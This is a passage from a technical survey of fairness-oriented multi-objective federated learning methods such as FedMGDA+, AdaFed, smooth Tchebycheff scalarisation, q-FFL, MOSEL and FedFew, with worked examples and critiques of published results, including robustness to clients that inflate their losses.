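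Other researchers had less success with FedMGDA+. In *FedMDFG* (2023), Pan, Wang and colleagues used a more uneven split, dividing CIFAR-10 into 200 pieces and giving two to each of 100 clients. They sampled ten clients per round, and FedMGDA+ reached 50.7% accuracy while FedAvg reached 68.3%. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang divided the data in the same way but trained a simpler network, and got 45.3% with FedMGDA+ and 46.9% with FedAvg. The gap was about 18 points in one study and under 2 in the other, which suggests that implementation and tuning account for much of the result.

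### Clients that inflate their losses

A client might exaggerate its loss to gain more influence over training, which works well against methods that favour clients with large losses. Hu and colleagues tested two such methods, AFL, which minimises the largest client loss, and q-FedAvg, which gives larger losses more weight. They used the Adult income dataset, with 413 people with doctorates in one client and 32,148 people without in the other. The doctorate client added a false constant to its loss, on a different scale for each method because the two measure loss differently.

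| Method | Constant added | Accuracy, everyone (%) | Accuracy, doctorates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | 0 | 83.3 | 77.9 |
| AFL | 1 | 81.9 | 74.3 |
| q-FedAvg (q = 5) | 0 | 83.3 | 76.8 |
| q-FedAvg (q = 5) | 10,000 | 81.1 | 73.5 |
| FedMGDA+ | any | 83.2 | 76.6 |
| Training on doctorates only | – | 81.1 | 72.8 |

The lie lowered accuracy for every client, including the one that told it, because it pushed training towards a model fitted to 413 people. FedMGDA+ was unaffected because, as in MGDA, a constant added to a client's loss cancels out of the change in that loss, so the client's update stays the same. FedAvg is immune for the same reason, as Hu and colleagues point out in the published version. This immunity gives FedMGDA+ an advantage over AFL and q-FedAvg, but not over FedAvg.

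Multiplying a client's loss by a constant greater than 1 also multiplies its gradient, which gives the client more influence over an average and less under plain MGDA. Dividing each update by its length removes both effects completely if the client takes a single local step. With several steps, the multiplied loss makes each one longer, so the client ends up at a different model and its update can change direction.

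Hu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with one dishonest client that took part in every round. The attack affected every method that lacked normalisation, q-FedAvg most of all. FedMGDA+ was slightly more accurate under attack than without it, which they call surprising.

Pan and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks on Fashion-MNIST, with 100 clients in every round, ten of them dishonest. When the dishonest clients made their updates 100 times longer, FedAvg fell from 85.9% to 10.3%, while FedMGDA+ stayed at 71.4%. But when they sent updates of zero, FedMGDA+ fell to 10.3% and FedAvg only to 54.6%. A zero update halts training just as a vanished gradient halts MGDA. Capping the weights may not prevent this, because with 100 clients and equal default weights, ε = 0.1 limits each client to a weight of 0.11, and ten zero updates can still receive all the weight.

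A subtler client could get the same result with an update of normal length. If it sends the exact opposite of an honest client's normalised update, the two cancel at equal weights, and MGDA finds no direction that helps both. Under a rule that protects every participant, any client can block an update, even when the updates are normalised.

### Fairness as an extra objective: FedMDFG

FedMGDA+ lowers every participating client's loss but does not tend to make the losses more equal. FedMDFG, by Pan and colleagues, measures unfairness as the angle between the vector of client losses and the vector (1, …, 1), so the angle is zero when all losses are equal. To make the losses more equal, the server adds another objective to the quadratic programme when this angle exceeds a chosen tolerance. If two clients have losses f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1, the extra objective is proportional to f₁ − 2f₂. It is zero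 at the current model, and lowering it brings f₁/f₂ below 2.

Pan and colleagues state that, unless the model is Pareto stationary, some direction lowers both the extra objective and every client's loss. This is true if the clients' gradients are linearly independent, but not in general. Suppose a model has one parameter and two clients, whose losses are 2 and 1 with gradients of −1 and −10. Raising the parameter lowers both losses, but the smaller one falls ten times as fast, so the ratio between them gets worse. Lowering the parameter raises both losses. FedMDFG would stop there, although both clients could still improve. This will seldom happen with large networks and few clients.

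The method also searches for a step size. The server sends out the direction and a large trial step, each client reports the loss it would have, and the server halves the step until every participant's loss falls enough. If the extra objective is active, the angle must shrink as well. These exchanges require little communication because each involves a single number per client. If no trial step passes, the server takes the largest one that lowers the total loss, so an individual client's loss can still rise.

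On the two-piece split of CIFAR-10, FedMDFG reached 74.6% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for FedAvg, and halved the angle between the clients' accuracies and perfect equality. The accuracy gain was much larger when each client held a single class, with FedMDFG reaching 69.0% and FedAvg 32.3%. In tests on two simpler image datasets, replacing FedMDFG's direction with a plain average made the results much worse. Leaving out the step-size search slightly raised final accuracy but made training very unstable.

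Pan and colleagues reproduced MGDA's problem with vanishing gradients in one experiment. They trained on a single client for 50 epochs, until its loss was almost zero, and then added nine others. FedMGDA+ stayed at 10% accuracy, where it started, while FedAvg reached 32.5% and FedMDFG 66.0%. FedMDFG avoids the problem by ignoring any client with a zero loss or zero gradient, though Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may temporarily sacrifice that client.

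### Faster progress for worse-off clients: AdaFed

AdaFed, by Mohajer Hamidi and Yang, sets each client's rate of improvement according to its loss. Clients send their losses fᵢ along with their updates, and the server finds a direction d for which gᵢ·d is proportional to fᵢ^γ. With γ = 1, a client with twice another's loss improves twice as fast.

The server finds d in two stages. It first turns the gradients into perpendicular vectors with a version of the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which removes from each gradient its components along the vectors already produced. AdaFed's version also rescales each vector according to the client's loss. The server then takes the shortest vector in the convex hull of these vectors. Because they are perpendicular, it can calculate the weights from their lengths without solving a quadratic programme.

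For the earlier gradients g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), with losses of 1 and 2 and γ = 1, the perpendicular vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 0.44). The direction d is about (0.049, 0.439). Client 1's loss falls at a rate of 0.195 and client 2's at 0.390.

The procedure requires linearly independent gradients, and making the losses fall in fixed proportions can slow progress when the gradients are nearly dependent. Suppose the gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), with the losses unchanged. The gradients point in almost the same direction, and MGDA lowers both losses at a rate of 1 per unit of distance moved. AdaFed must lower client 2's loss twice as fast as client 1's, which it can do only by moving mostly along the second coordinate, where the two gradients differ. The losses then fall at rates of only 0.10 for client 1 and 0.20 for client 2.

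Mohajer Hamidi and Yang compared the methods on seven main datasets. On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, AdaFed's average accuracy was 46.4%, close to FedAvg's 46.9%. The worst 5% of clients averaged 31.1% with AdaFed, 24.0% with FedMGDA+ and 19.8% with FedAvg. The standard deviations printed for that experiment cannot be right. If five of FedAvg's clients average 19.8% and another five average 69.3%, around an overall mean of 46.9%, the standard deviation is at least 7.8 points, but the table gives 3.54. On handwritten letters, where each client had five of the ten letters, AdaFed averaged 92.2%, FedMGDA+ 85.4% and FedAvg 79.2%.

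Using the reported losses restores the incentive to exaggerate that FedMGDA+ had removed. In the two-client example, client 1's loss falls half as fast as client 2's if client 1 reports a loss of 1, but five times as fast if it reports 10. FedMDFG's extra objective also relies on reported losses, but the attacks that Pan and colleagues tried altered only the gradients, not the reported losses.

### Staying closer to the average: FedMC+ and CR-FMOL

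In *Multi-objective federated learning*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2025) present FedMC+, which keeps the average loss as its main objective. A secondary objective adjusts the averaged gradient to reduce its conflict with the client gradient that deviates most from it. This favours clients that start badly and slows those that start well, though the latter eventually reach the same accuracy as they would without the adjustment. FedMC+ adds a decaying hyperparameter, a sliding window and a selection of clients that balances the data. Shen and colleagues report 4.5% higher accuracy and 22% less dispersion than leading methods.

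Rao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Multi-Objective Learning with Controlled Pareto Frontiers*, propose CR-FMOL, which restricts the weight vector to a cone within an angle C of the vector of equal weights. This has much the same effect as ε in FedMGDA+. With ten clients in a round, equal weighting would give each client a weight of 0.10. A 15° cone caps each weight at 0.18, and a 30° cone caps it at 0.27.

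In Rao and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, FedAvg reached about 70% accuracy after 1,000 rounds and CR-FMOL about 50%. CR-FMOL was also less fair. Its spread across clients was 27.7 points with the 30° cone and 25.4 with the 15° cone, compared with 24.6 for FedAvg. They take the improvement from 30° to 15° as a sign that the cone promotes fairness. A simpler explanation is that a narrower cone forces the weights closer to equality, which makes the method more like FedAvg, which had the smallest spread.

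The CR-FMOL paper reports that the method catches up with FedAvg at round 1,550, but this is a forecast, because the hardware allowed at most 1,000 rounds. The paper also claims a gain for the worst-served client but gives no figure, only the unfilled placeholder "up to X%".

### When a participant can still lose

Hu and colleagues write that FedMGDA+ "refrains from sacrificing the performance of any participating user", which they suggest gives clients a reason to take part. To check for such sacrifices, they recorded the share of participants whose training loss did not rise in each round on CIFAR-10. FedMGDA+ had a higher share than the other methods throughout. With batches of ten, its share stayed below 100%, which they attribute to noise in the updates. It approached 100% when clients took one step on all their data and the server's step size decayed. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang found that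 the shares for both AdaFed and FedMGDA+ approached 100% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with slight fluctuations.

Local steps can also break the guarantee, even with exact gradients. In the earlier example of two clients with quadratic losses, the best compromise is (0.909, 0.091), where each client has a loss of 0.455. Suppose FedMGDA+ starts there, both clients take part in every round, and each takes 20 local steps of size 0.05 on all its data. MGDA would not move from this point because the true gradients cancel, but client drift prevents the updates from cancelling. If the server takes small steps, the model moves to (0.609, 0.391), which is also FedAvg's limit in this example, and both losses rise in every round, up to 0.949. The quadratic programme protects clients against each other's updates, but it cannot correct updates that do not accurately reflect the clients' own losses.

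Clients that sit out a round have no protection. Suppose the model in the toy problem with optima at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) starts at (0, 0), and the server alternates between the two clients, picking one per round. Client 1 moves the model to (−η, 0), and client 2 moves it back to (0, 0). Neither client is better off after two rounds, even though each gains in the round it joins. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with ten participants per round, the other 90 clients were unprotected in the same way. FedMDFG reduces the problem by including the last gradients of clients that took part in the previous round but not in the current one. Those gradients are out of date, and FedMDFG doesn't include gradients from clients that have been away for longer.

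Hu and colleagues see sampling clients as an advantage, partly because training can continue when a larger set of clients would have no common descent direction. But if no direction helps all clients, a step that helps the sampled ones fails to help at least one of the others, and usually harms it.

Large steps can also raise some clients' losses, as they can under MGDA. For AdaFed, Mohajer Hamidi and Yang prove that no loss rises if the step size is at most 2/L times the smallest fᵢ^γ, where L bounds how quickly the gradients change. The client with the lowest loss therefore limits the step size for everyone.

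Finally, the guarantee compares a client's loss with its loss under the model at the start of the round. A client's loss can fall in every round it joins and still end up higher than it was at the beginning of training, because it can rise in the rounds the client misses. The guarantee also covers only training loss, so a client's accuracy on new data can fall even when its training loss does not rise.

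### Whether these methods reached a non-convex part of the front

Hu and colleagues also recommend FedMGDA+ because it can reach Pareto-stationary models that FedAvg may miss. Neither their experiments nor the others described here test whether it reached such models.

Models on a non-convex part of the front minimise no weighted sum of the clients' losses, so high average accuracy is not evidence that a method has found one. If FedMGDA+ had reached a lower average training loss than FedAvg with equal weights, this would have shown that FedAvg had failed to minimise its own objective, not that FedMGDA+ had found a compromise that minimising a weighted sum could not find. A gain in test accuracy alone may come from better generalisation.

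A small spread between the clients' losses is no better as evidence. Model D in the first table of losses gives both clients the same loss, but model B gives each of them a lower one. Equal losses can also lie on a convex part of the front, where minimizing a suitable weighted sum would find them.

A direct check would be to train models on many weighted sums of the client losses and compare their loss vectors with the new model's. The new model's loss vector would have to lie above the lower convex boundary of those vectors, and no other model could dominate it. This is practical for two or three clients, but with 100 clients there are 99 independent weights to vary.

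## How can a chosen compromise on a non-convex front be reached?

Minimising the largest weighted loss, instead of the weighted sum, can reach any compromise on a front, convex or not. This is Tchebycheff scalarisation:

minimise over x: maxᵢ λᵢ(fᵢ(x) − zᵢ).

The weights λᵢ form the preference vector, and zᵢ is client i's ideal value, set at or slightly below the lowest loss the client could have if the model served only that client. The method rests on a theorem, given in the survey by Chen, Lin and colleagues, that a model is weakly Pareto optimal if and only if it minimises this maximum for some preference vector.

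A short proof assumes that every zᵢ lies strictly below client i's attainable losses. If x is weakly Pareto optimal, weights proportional to 1/(fᵢ(x) − zᵢ) make all the weighted losses at x equal. A model with a smaller maximum weighted loss would then be strictly better than x for every client, which contradicts weak Pareto optimality, so x is a minimiser. Conversely, every minimiser is weakly Pareto optimal, because a model that was strictly better for every client would have a smaller maximum.

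In a plot of two clients' losses, points with the same weighted maximum form a right-angled corner, whereas points with the same weighted sum form a straight line. The corner can reach into a dent in the front where the line can't. With ideal values of zero, weights of 0.71 and 0.29 select model E from the earlier example, which no weighted sum could select.

In the two-client example with exponential losses, equal weights give w = 0, where both losses are 0.632. Moving right raises client 2's loss above that value, and moving left raises client 1's. Other weights give the rest of the front. For example, the losses at w = 0.3 are 0.387 and 0.815, so weights in the inverse ratio, 0.68 and 0.32, give that model. The chosen model also changes smoothly with the weights. Raising λ₁ from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the best model from about −0.017 to 0.017, whereas the same change in a weighted sum moves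 it from −0.96 to 0.96.

A minimiser may be only weakly Pareto optimal. With weights of 0.62 and 0.38, models B and C from the first table tie at 0.124, although B is better for client 2. In a paper on robot navigation, *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026) break such ties by adding a very small multiple of the sum of the losses.

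### Smoothing the maximum

The maximum has a kink wherever two weighted losses are equal, and the desired compromise usually lies at such a kink. At w = 0 the slope jumps from −0.37 to 0.37, so gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps overshooting. For convex losses, reducing the error tenfold can take a hundred times as many steps, compared with ten times as many for a smooth function.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace the maximum with

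g(x) = μ log Σᵢ exp(λᵢ(fᵢ(x) − zᵢ)/μ),

where μ > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. This function is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most μ log m. Its gradient combines all the clients' gradients, with most weight on those whose weighted losses are largest. Since g is a single number, one machine needs only one backward pass per step and no quadratic programme.

Smoothing also helps when the worst-off client's loss has levelled off, as client 2's has at w = 3 in the two-client example. Descent on the hard maximum uses only client 2's tiny slope, so the model hardly moves. With μ = 0.1 and equal weights on the two clients' losses, client 1's slope of 0.073 receives 48% of the weight in the smoothed gradient and brings the model back.

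Too much smoothing brings back the problem with weighted sums, because the objective approaches a weighted sum as μ grows (*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, 2026). In the two-client example with weights of one half, w = 0 is the global minimum as long as μ is at most 1/e, about 0.37, but at μ = 1 the minimisers are at w = ±0.92.

Even a moderate μ can shift the compromise. The weights that give w = 0.3 under the hard maximum give 0.32 with μ = 0.01 but 0.55 with μ = 0.1. Lin, Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there is a threshold for μ below which every Pareto-optimal model minimises g for some weights. Users don't know this threshold in advance, and no single μ was best across the five engineering problems where the team varied it.

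Their clearest evidence that the method finds solutions weighted sums miss comes from small design problems with known fronts. For each problem, they trained a model that maps preferences to solutions and measured how much of the region dominated by the true front its solutions left uncovered. Smooth Tchebycheff did best on 10 of 11 problems, and on three of the synthetic ones the weighted sum left more than 20 times as much uncovered. None of these problems involved training a neural network on clients' data.

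### Protecting the worst-off client

Several fairness methods minimise a maximum for reasons unrelated to the shape of the front. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, start from the fact that nobody knows which mixture of clients will use the finished model. Their method, AFL, minimises the loss on the worst mixture:

minimise over x: max over λ of Σᵢ λᵢfᵢ(x).

A weighted average is largest when all the weight is on its largest term, so AFL minimises the largest client loss if it allows every mixture. This is Tchebycheff scalarisation with equal weights and ideal values of zero, and it selects w = 0 in the two-client example. AFL can restrict the mixtures to a smaller set, which brings it closer to an ordinary average.

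Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, applies the same objective to predefined groups in one dataset. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) found that it fails when applied naively to large networks. Such a network can fit all its training data, so every group's training loss is close to zero and the maximum no longer distinguishes between models. The remaining differences appear only on new data. With a stronger penalty on large parameters or early stopping, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks.

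Minimax Pareto fairness, by Martinez and colleagues, also minimizes the largest group loss, but only among Pareto-optimal models. This rules out models that are needlessly bad for groups other than the worst-off one. However, the algorithm searches by adjusting the weights in a weighted sum of the group losses, and its justification requires that weighted sums reach the whole front, which they don't in the two-client example.

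### Raising the losses to a power

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, considered AFL too rigid, because it attends only to the worst client. Their objective, q-FFL, has a parameter q that sets how much large losses count:

minimise over x: Σᵢ pᵢ fᵢ(x)^(q+1) / (q + 1).

At q = 0 this is the usual weighted sum, and as q grows it approaches the largest loss. In a plot of two clients' losses, the contours are straight lines at q = 0 and arcs of ellipses at q = 1 (circles if the clients have equal weights). They approach right-angled corners as q increases. A contour can touch a non-convex front from below at a chosen point if it bends more sharply there than the front does.

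For the two-client example with equal weights, the second derivative shows when this happens. At w = 0 each loss is f = 1 − 1/e, the slopes are ±2/e and both second derivatives are −2/e. The objective therefore curves upwards if

q · (2/e)² > f · (2/e), or q > (e − 1)/2 ≈ 0.86.

The point w = 0 is a local maximum below this value and the global minimum above it. A modest q is therefore enough here, but a more sharply bent front would need a larger q.

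Zhang and colleagues place q-FFL in a wider family of objectives by working out how much weight each one gives a client's gradient. The last column below gives the share of the weight that goes to a client with loss 0.8 when another client has loss 0.4 and the default weights pᵢ are equal.

| Method | Weight on client i's gradient | Share of the worse-off client |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | pᵢ | 0.50 |
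| q-FFL, q = 1 | pᵢfᵢ^q | 0.67 |
| PropFair, M = 1 | pᵢ/(M − fᵢ) | 0.75 |
| TERM, α = 5 | pᵢe^(αfᵢ) | 0.88 |
| AFL | all on the largest loss | 1.00 |

TERM, or tilted empirical risk minimisation, is equivalent to smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation with μ = 1/α when the clients have equal weights. PropFair, by Zhang and colleagues, treats M − fᵢ as client i's utility and maximises the weighted sum of the logarithms of the utilities. If the set of attainable utilities is convex, no move away from PropFair's solution gives the clients a positive average percentage change in utility. With M = 1, PropFair turns the exponential losses of the two-client example into squared distances, so varying the weights reaches the whole front.

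Zhang and colleagues describe these methods as essentially FedAvg with well-chosen weights, provided that a duality condition holds. That condition can fail on a non-convex front. At w = 0, both clients have equal weights in the table, but FedAvg with fixed equal weights moves away from that model. q-FFL keeps the model there by changing the weights. If w moves right, client 2's loss rises, its weight grows, and the next step pushes the model back.

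Li and colleagues use q-FedAvg to run q-FFL with several local steps. Each client trains the server's model w into its own model wᵢ, then multiplies the change by its loss raised to the power q. The server adds up these changes and divides the total by the sum of estimates of how sharply each client's term in the objective curves. This keeps the steps from growing too long as q rises, so a step size tuned at q = 0 can be used for other values. Across their datasets, q-FFL cut the variance of accuracy between clients by 45% on average, while average accuracy stayed about the same.

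### Noisy losses, inflated losses and the cost to everyone else

A client can have a large loss simply because its labels are hard to predict, even if it isn't being neglected. An example that Mohri and colleagues use to support AFL shows this problem. Two clients hold copies of the same input. Client 1 always labels it 1, while client 2 labels it 0 and 1 equally often. The model outputs the probability of label 1.

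| What the model minimises | Probability of label 1 | Loss of client 1 | Loss of client 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average loss | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.562 |
| largest loss (AFL) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| largest regret | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.916 | 0.570 |

Mohri and colleagues conclude that the usual average can leave the worst-off client's loss 0.144 higher than necessary, however much data there is. That is correct, but AFL raises client 1's loss by almost three times as much as it lowers client 2's. Client 2's labels are coin tosses, so no model can bring its loss below 0.693, and AFL reaches that limit by making the model useless to client 1.

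The remedy in the last row is to compare each client's loss with the best loss attainable for that client. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) calls the difference regret and minimises the largest regret, whereas group DRO uses the raw losses. Tchebycheff scalarisation makes the same comparison if each client's ideal value equals its best attainable loss. In the example, the ideal values are 0 for client 1 and 0.693 for client 2, and both regrets are 0.223 at the solution.

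Using regret also partly addresses the problem that clients can exaggerate their losses. The experiments with false constants on the Adult dataset showed that AFL and q-FedAvg give more influence to a client that inflates its loss. A constant added to the loss cancels out of the regret if the client's best loss includes it too. But a client that trains its own reference model could also lie about its best loss, and a client with few examples may estimate it badly.

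The largest loss is also unreliable when clients have little data. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that AFL's guarantee for new data depends on the size of the smallest client's dataset, and a phone typically holds only a few hundred examples. It therefore pools clients into larger domains and protects the worst domain. Mohri and colleagues also recommend clusters when there are many clients. However, pooling does not protect a badly served client inside a well-served cluster.

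The harm to other clients depends on how far the weights move. *Fed-Equilibrium Framework for Topological Pareto Control* (2026) varied the weight of a minority in a clinical federation. FedAvg's default, an effective weight of about 0.03, gave a loss of 0.985 for the majority and 0.857 for the minority. Raising the weight to 2 lowered these losses to 0.981 and 0.340, but weights above 10 pushed the majority's loss past 1.6. The paper describes the front as convex, in which case weighted sums suffice. However, its FedAvg model cannot be on that front, because the model with weight 2 dominates it. Part of the improvement therefore came from better training or generalisation rather than a different trade-off.

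### How much worse a weighted sum can be

A weighted sum can miss the best compromise by only a limited factor. For non-negative losses and weights, Kalavadia and colleagues prove that the model minimising the weighted sum has a weighted maximum at most m times the best possible one, where m is the number of objectives. Let S(x) be the weighted sum of the losses and T(x) their weighted maximum, with the same weights, and let x_S and x_T be the models that minimise them. Then

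T(x_S) ≤ S(x_S) ≤ S(x_T) ≤ m · T(x_T).

The first inequality holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as each term. The second holds because x_S minimises S. The third holds because each of the m terms of S(x_T) is at most T(x_T).

In the two-client example with equal weights, the weighted sum leaves one client with a loss of 0.978, compared with 0.632 at w = 0. The ratio is 1.55, below the limit of 2. The ratio gets closer to 2 when the choice is among three models with losses (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.51, 0.51). The weighted sum never selects the third model, whatever its weights, and the largest loss of each of the other two is 1.96 times as high.

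The bound is useful with a few clients but weak with many, since a factor of 100 rules out very little. It also depends on where the loss scale has its zero. If every loss includes a large amount that no model can remove, the ratio between two models' losses may be close to 1 even when one of them performs badly for a client.

### What gradient descent finds instead

All these claims concern global minima, which no method is guaranteed to find when training a neural network. The gradient of the smooth Tchebycheff objective is a positive multiple of a convex combination of the clients' gradients, so the model is Pareto stationary wherever that gradient is zero. MGDA also guarantees only Pareto stationarity. Lin, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their smooth objective and add that the hard maximum shares it.

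A stationary model may not match the preference that the weights express. In the earlier example of a loss with two valleys, descent on the largest loss can still stop in the shallower one. Convex losses avoid this problem because their weighted maximum is also convex. But they also produce a convex front, which weighted sums could already reach. The method's global guarantee is least secure for the non-convex fronts that motivate it.

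One common way to handle the maximum is to lower the weighted loss by gradient descent on the model while raising it by gradient ascent on the client weights. In the two-client example, this scheme cannot settle at w = 0. With equal weights, the weighted loss curves downwards there, so descent amplifies any small deviation, and ascent corrects the weights only after the two losses have diverged. Linearising the two updates shows that the deviation grows for every ratio of their step sizes.

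Retraining fully after each change of weights doesn't help either, because the model jumps between −0.96 and 0.96. The best worst-case loss is 0.632 if the model is chosen before the weights, but the value is 0.490 if the weights are chosen first. The two values are equal when the front is convex. Gradient descent on the smoothed maximum instead recomputes the weights from the current losses at every step, and with μ = 0.1 it returns the model to w = 0.

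### Steering the gradients towards a preference

Another group of methods keeps the clients' gradients separate, as MGDA does, and adds information about which trade-off the user wants. Pareto multi-task learning, by Lin, Zhen and colleagues, divides the space of losses into regions. The user supplies several preference vectors, and each region contains the loss vectors that make a smaller angle with its own preference vector than with any other. The method trains one model per region in two stages:

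1. It takes gradient steps that reduce the violated constraints until the model's losses lie in the region.
2. It then looks for a direction that lowers every loss and also every constraint that the model is close to violating. It stops when there is none.

On the multi-parameter version of the exponential example, ten runs produced models spread across the front, whereas weighted sums found only its extremes. The method controls which region of the front a model reaches, but not the exact point. Suppose the two-client example has three preference vectors, one along each axis and one halfway between them. The middle region then contains the models with w between about −0.35 and 0.35. Training that starts at w = 0.9 enters the middle region at 0.35 and stops there, because every model between −1 and 1 is already stationary. More regions give finer control but require more training runs.

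Exact Pareto optimal search aims for the point on the front where the losses, multiplied by the user's preference weights, are all equal. Reaching it from elsewhere on the front requires raising some client's loss, which MGDA is designed to avoid. *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning* (Mahapatra, 2021) therefore combines descent with controlled ascent, so that training can move along the front to the preferred point and reach it from different starting models. In the two-client example, moving from w = 0.9 to an equal compromise raises client 1's loss from 0.01 to 0.63.

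The target is closely related to the weighted maximum. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) proves that a weakly Pareto-optimal model with equal weighted losses also minimises their maximum. Such a model need not exist. Suppose the weights are equal, client 1's loss is at most 0.3 everywhere on the front, and client 2's is always at least 0.5. No model on the front then makes the losses equal, and forcing them to be equal would harm client 1 without helping client 2. Minimising the maximum would instead give client 2 its lowest possible loss.

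*FERERO* (Chen, Saif and colleagues, 2024) accepts two kinds of preference. Absolute preferences are linear constraints on the losses, such as a limit of 0.3 for one hospital or a rule that client 1's loss must be twice client 2's. Relative preferences change what counts as an improvement. Ordinary dominance requires that no client's loss rise, but a user could also accept a small rise for one client in exchange for a large fall for another. The user specifies which exchanges are acceptable with a polyhedral cone, a set of directions bounded by flat faces. Unlike Pareto multi-task learning, the method doesn't need a separate stage to satisfy the constraints, and it has a version for noisy gradients.

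### Learning the whole front in one model: MOSEL

A user who doesn't know the right preference in advance may want to compare many compromises. Training a separate model for each takes a lot of computation, so some methods train one network that takes the preference vector as an extra input. Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026) propose one such method, MOSEL, in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*.

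MOSEL splits a network into two parts. The first turns the input into a representation and does not depend on the preference. The second receives the representation and the preference vector r, and makes the prediction. In ResNet-34, a standard image network, the split comes after the third of four groups of layers. A small added layer rescales and shifts each channel of the representation according to r. Each training step works as follows:

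1. Draw a random preference vector r from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that sum to 1.
2. Run a batch of data through both parts and calculate every loss.
3. Combine the losses into one number, using either a weighted sum or smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation with weights r.
4. Run one backward pass and update both parts, with a smaller step size for the second.

The different step sizes come from a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The second part of the network is the leader. The first part is the follower, and it adapts faster so that it stays close to its best response to the leader.

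Celik and colleagues prove that any solution of their training problem is Pareto stationary. At a solution for a given r, the combined loss has zero gradient with respect to both parts. Because both gradients use the same positive weights on the objectives, a convex combination of the objectives' full gradients is also zero.

However, the proof requires one setting of the first part to be optimal for every r, and such a setting may not exist. Training with random preferences makes the gradient of the first part zero only on average over r. In the earlier example with two quadratic losses, suppose the first part of the model holds x and the second chooses y from the preference. With r drawn evenly, training settles at x = 0.909 for every user. A user who puts 0.9 of the weight on client 1 then gets y = 0.011. That model is not Pareto stationary, because lowering x slightly and raising y by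 twice as much would reduce both clients' losses. Giving the second part more influence over the prediction could reduce the problem, but the theorem doesn't show that this would eliminate it.

The experiments measured the quality of the fronts directly, though not the stationarity gap. In one set, the objectives were accuracy and equal treatment of demographic groups, and the score was relative hypervolume, the share of a reference region that the models dominate. Each network produced models for 25 preferences. The results on test data include COSMOS, an earlier method of the same kind, and a standard classifier with thresholds adjusted for each group after training:

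| Dataset | MOSEL, weighted sum | MOSEL, smooth Tchebycheff | COSMOS | Adjusted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 0.849 | 0.776 | 0.830 | 0.618 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.568 | 0.560 | 0.567 | 0.645 |
| Default (credit) | 0.922 | 0.897 | 0.905 | 0.925 |
| FairFace (faces) | 0.701 | 0.734 | 0.176 | 0.708 |

MOSEL scores far higher than COSMOS on the face images, but the differences elsewhere are small. Celik and colleagues write that both versions of MOSEL, weighted-sum and Tchebycheff, consistently match or beat COSMOS, but the Tchebycheff version does worse than COSMOS on Adult. The comparison between the two versions matters more for non-convex fronts. Only the Tchebycheff version can in principle reach the non-convex parts of a front, yet the weighted-sum version scored higher on three of four datasets, and on the fourth the gap was within the variation between runs.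 Either these fronts have no important non-convex parts or training did not exploit them.

Hypervolume can also hide unreliable outputs. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained preference-conditioned agents on resource-allocation problems with smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation. They note that a few good solutions can produce a high score, so they also count how many of a model's solutions are dominated by its other solutions. On FairFace, about 11 of MOSEL's 25 models were not dominated by any of the others, compared with 2 for COSMOS. A user who picked a preference at random would more often than not get a model that was worse on both objectives than the model for some other preference.

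MOSEL's clearest advantage is that it adds little computation. On a face-attribute recognition network with 17.5 million parameters, it added 672 parameters and took the same time as ordinary training with equal weights. MGDA took three times as long to produce a single compromise. In simpler tests with two image-recognition tasks, MOSEL also came closer than the other methods to the best error on both tasks at once. Celik and colleagues did not test it on separate clients, and they point out that choosing a preference vector becomes harder as the number of objectives grows; a federation of 100 hospitals, for example, would have to agree on 100 weights.

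### Training a few models for many clients

Covering a whole front soon becomes impossible as clients are added. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning*, estimate that with ten clients, it would take about 10¹⁸ models to have one within 0.01 of every point on the front. They argue that each client needs only one model that suits it, not the whole front. Their method, FedFew, trains K shared models for M clients, with K much smaller than M, and each client uses whichever model has the lowest loss on its data.

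The objective adapts Tchebycheff scalarisation to a set of models:

minimise over x₁, …, x_K: maxᵢ minₖ fᵢ(xₖ).

For the two-client example and K = 2, the solution is w = 1 for client 1 and w = −1 for client 2, and both losses are zero. The objective comes from *Few for Many* (2024), which proves that every model in an optimal set is weakly Pareto optimal when the maximum and minimum are smoothed. FedFew smooths both in the same way. Each round has four steps:

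1. The server sends all K models to the clients.
2. Each client trains every model on its own data and returns K gradients and K losses.
3. The server gives more weight to clients for which all the models are bad and, for each client, to the models that already suit it best.
4. It combines the gradients with these weights and updates every model.

The models gradually specialise without anyone assigning clients to clusters, but three models require about three times the communication and local computation of one.

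Guo and colleagues bound the average excess loss, compared with giving each client its own best model, by

((M − K)/M) · Δ + a term that shrinks as clients have more data.

Here Δ is the largest excess loss that any client would suffer from using another client's best model. The first term follows from giving K clients their own best models and letting the rest choose among them. It is a weak guarantee when K is small, since with 3 models and 100 clients it is 97% of Δ. Guo and colleagues nevertheless report that three models beat other personalised methods across seven datasets, including medical images. A likely reason is that real clients form a few groups with similar members, which the bound does not take into account.

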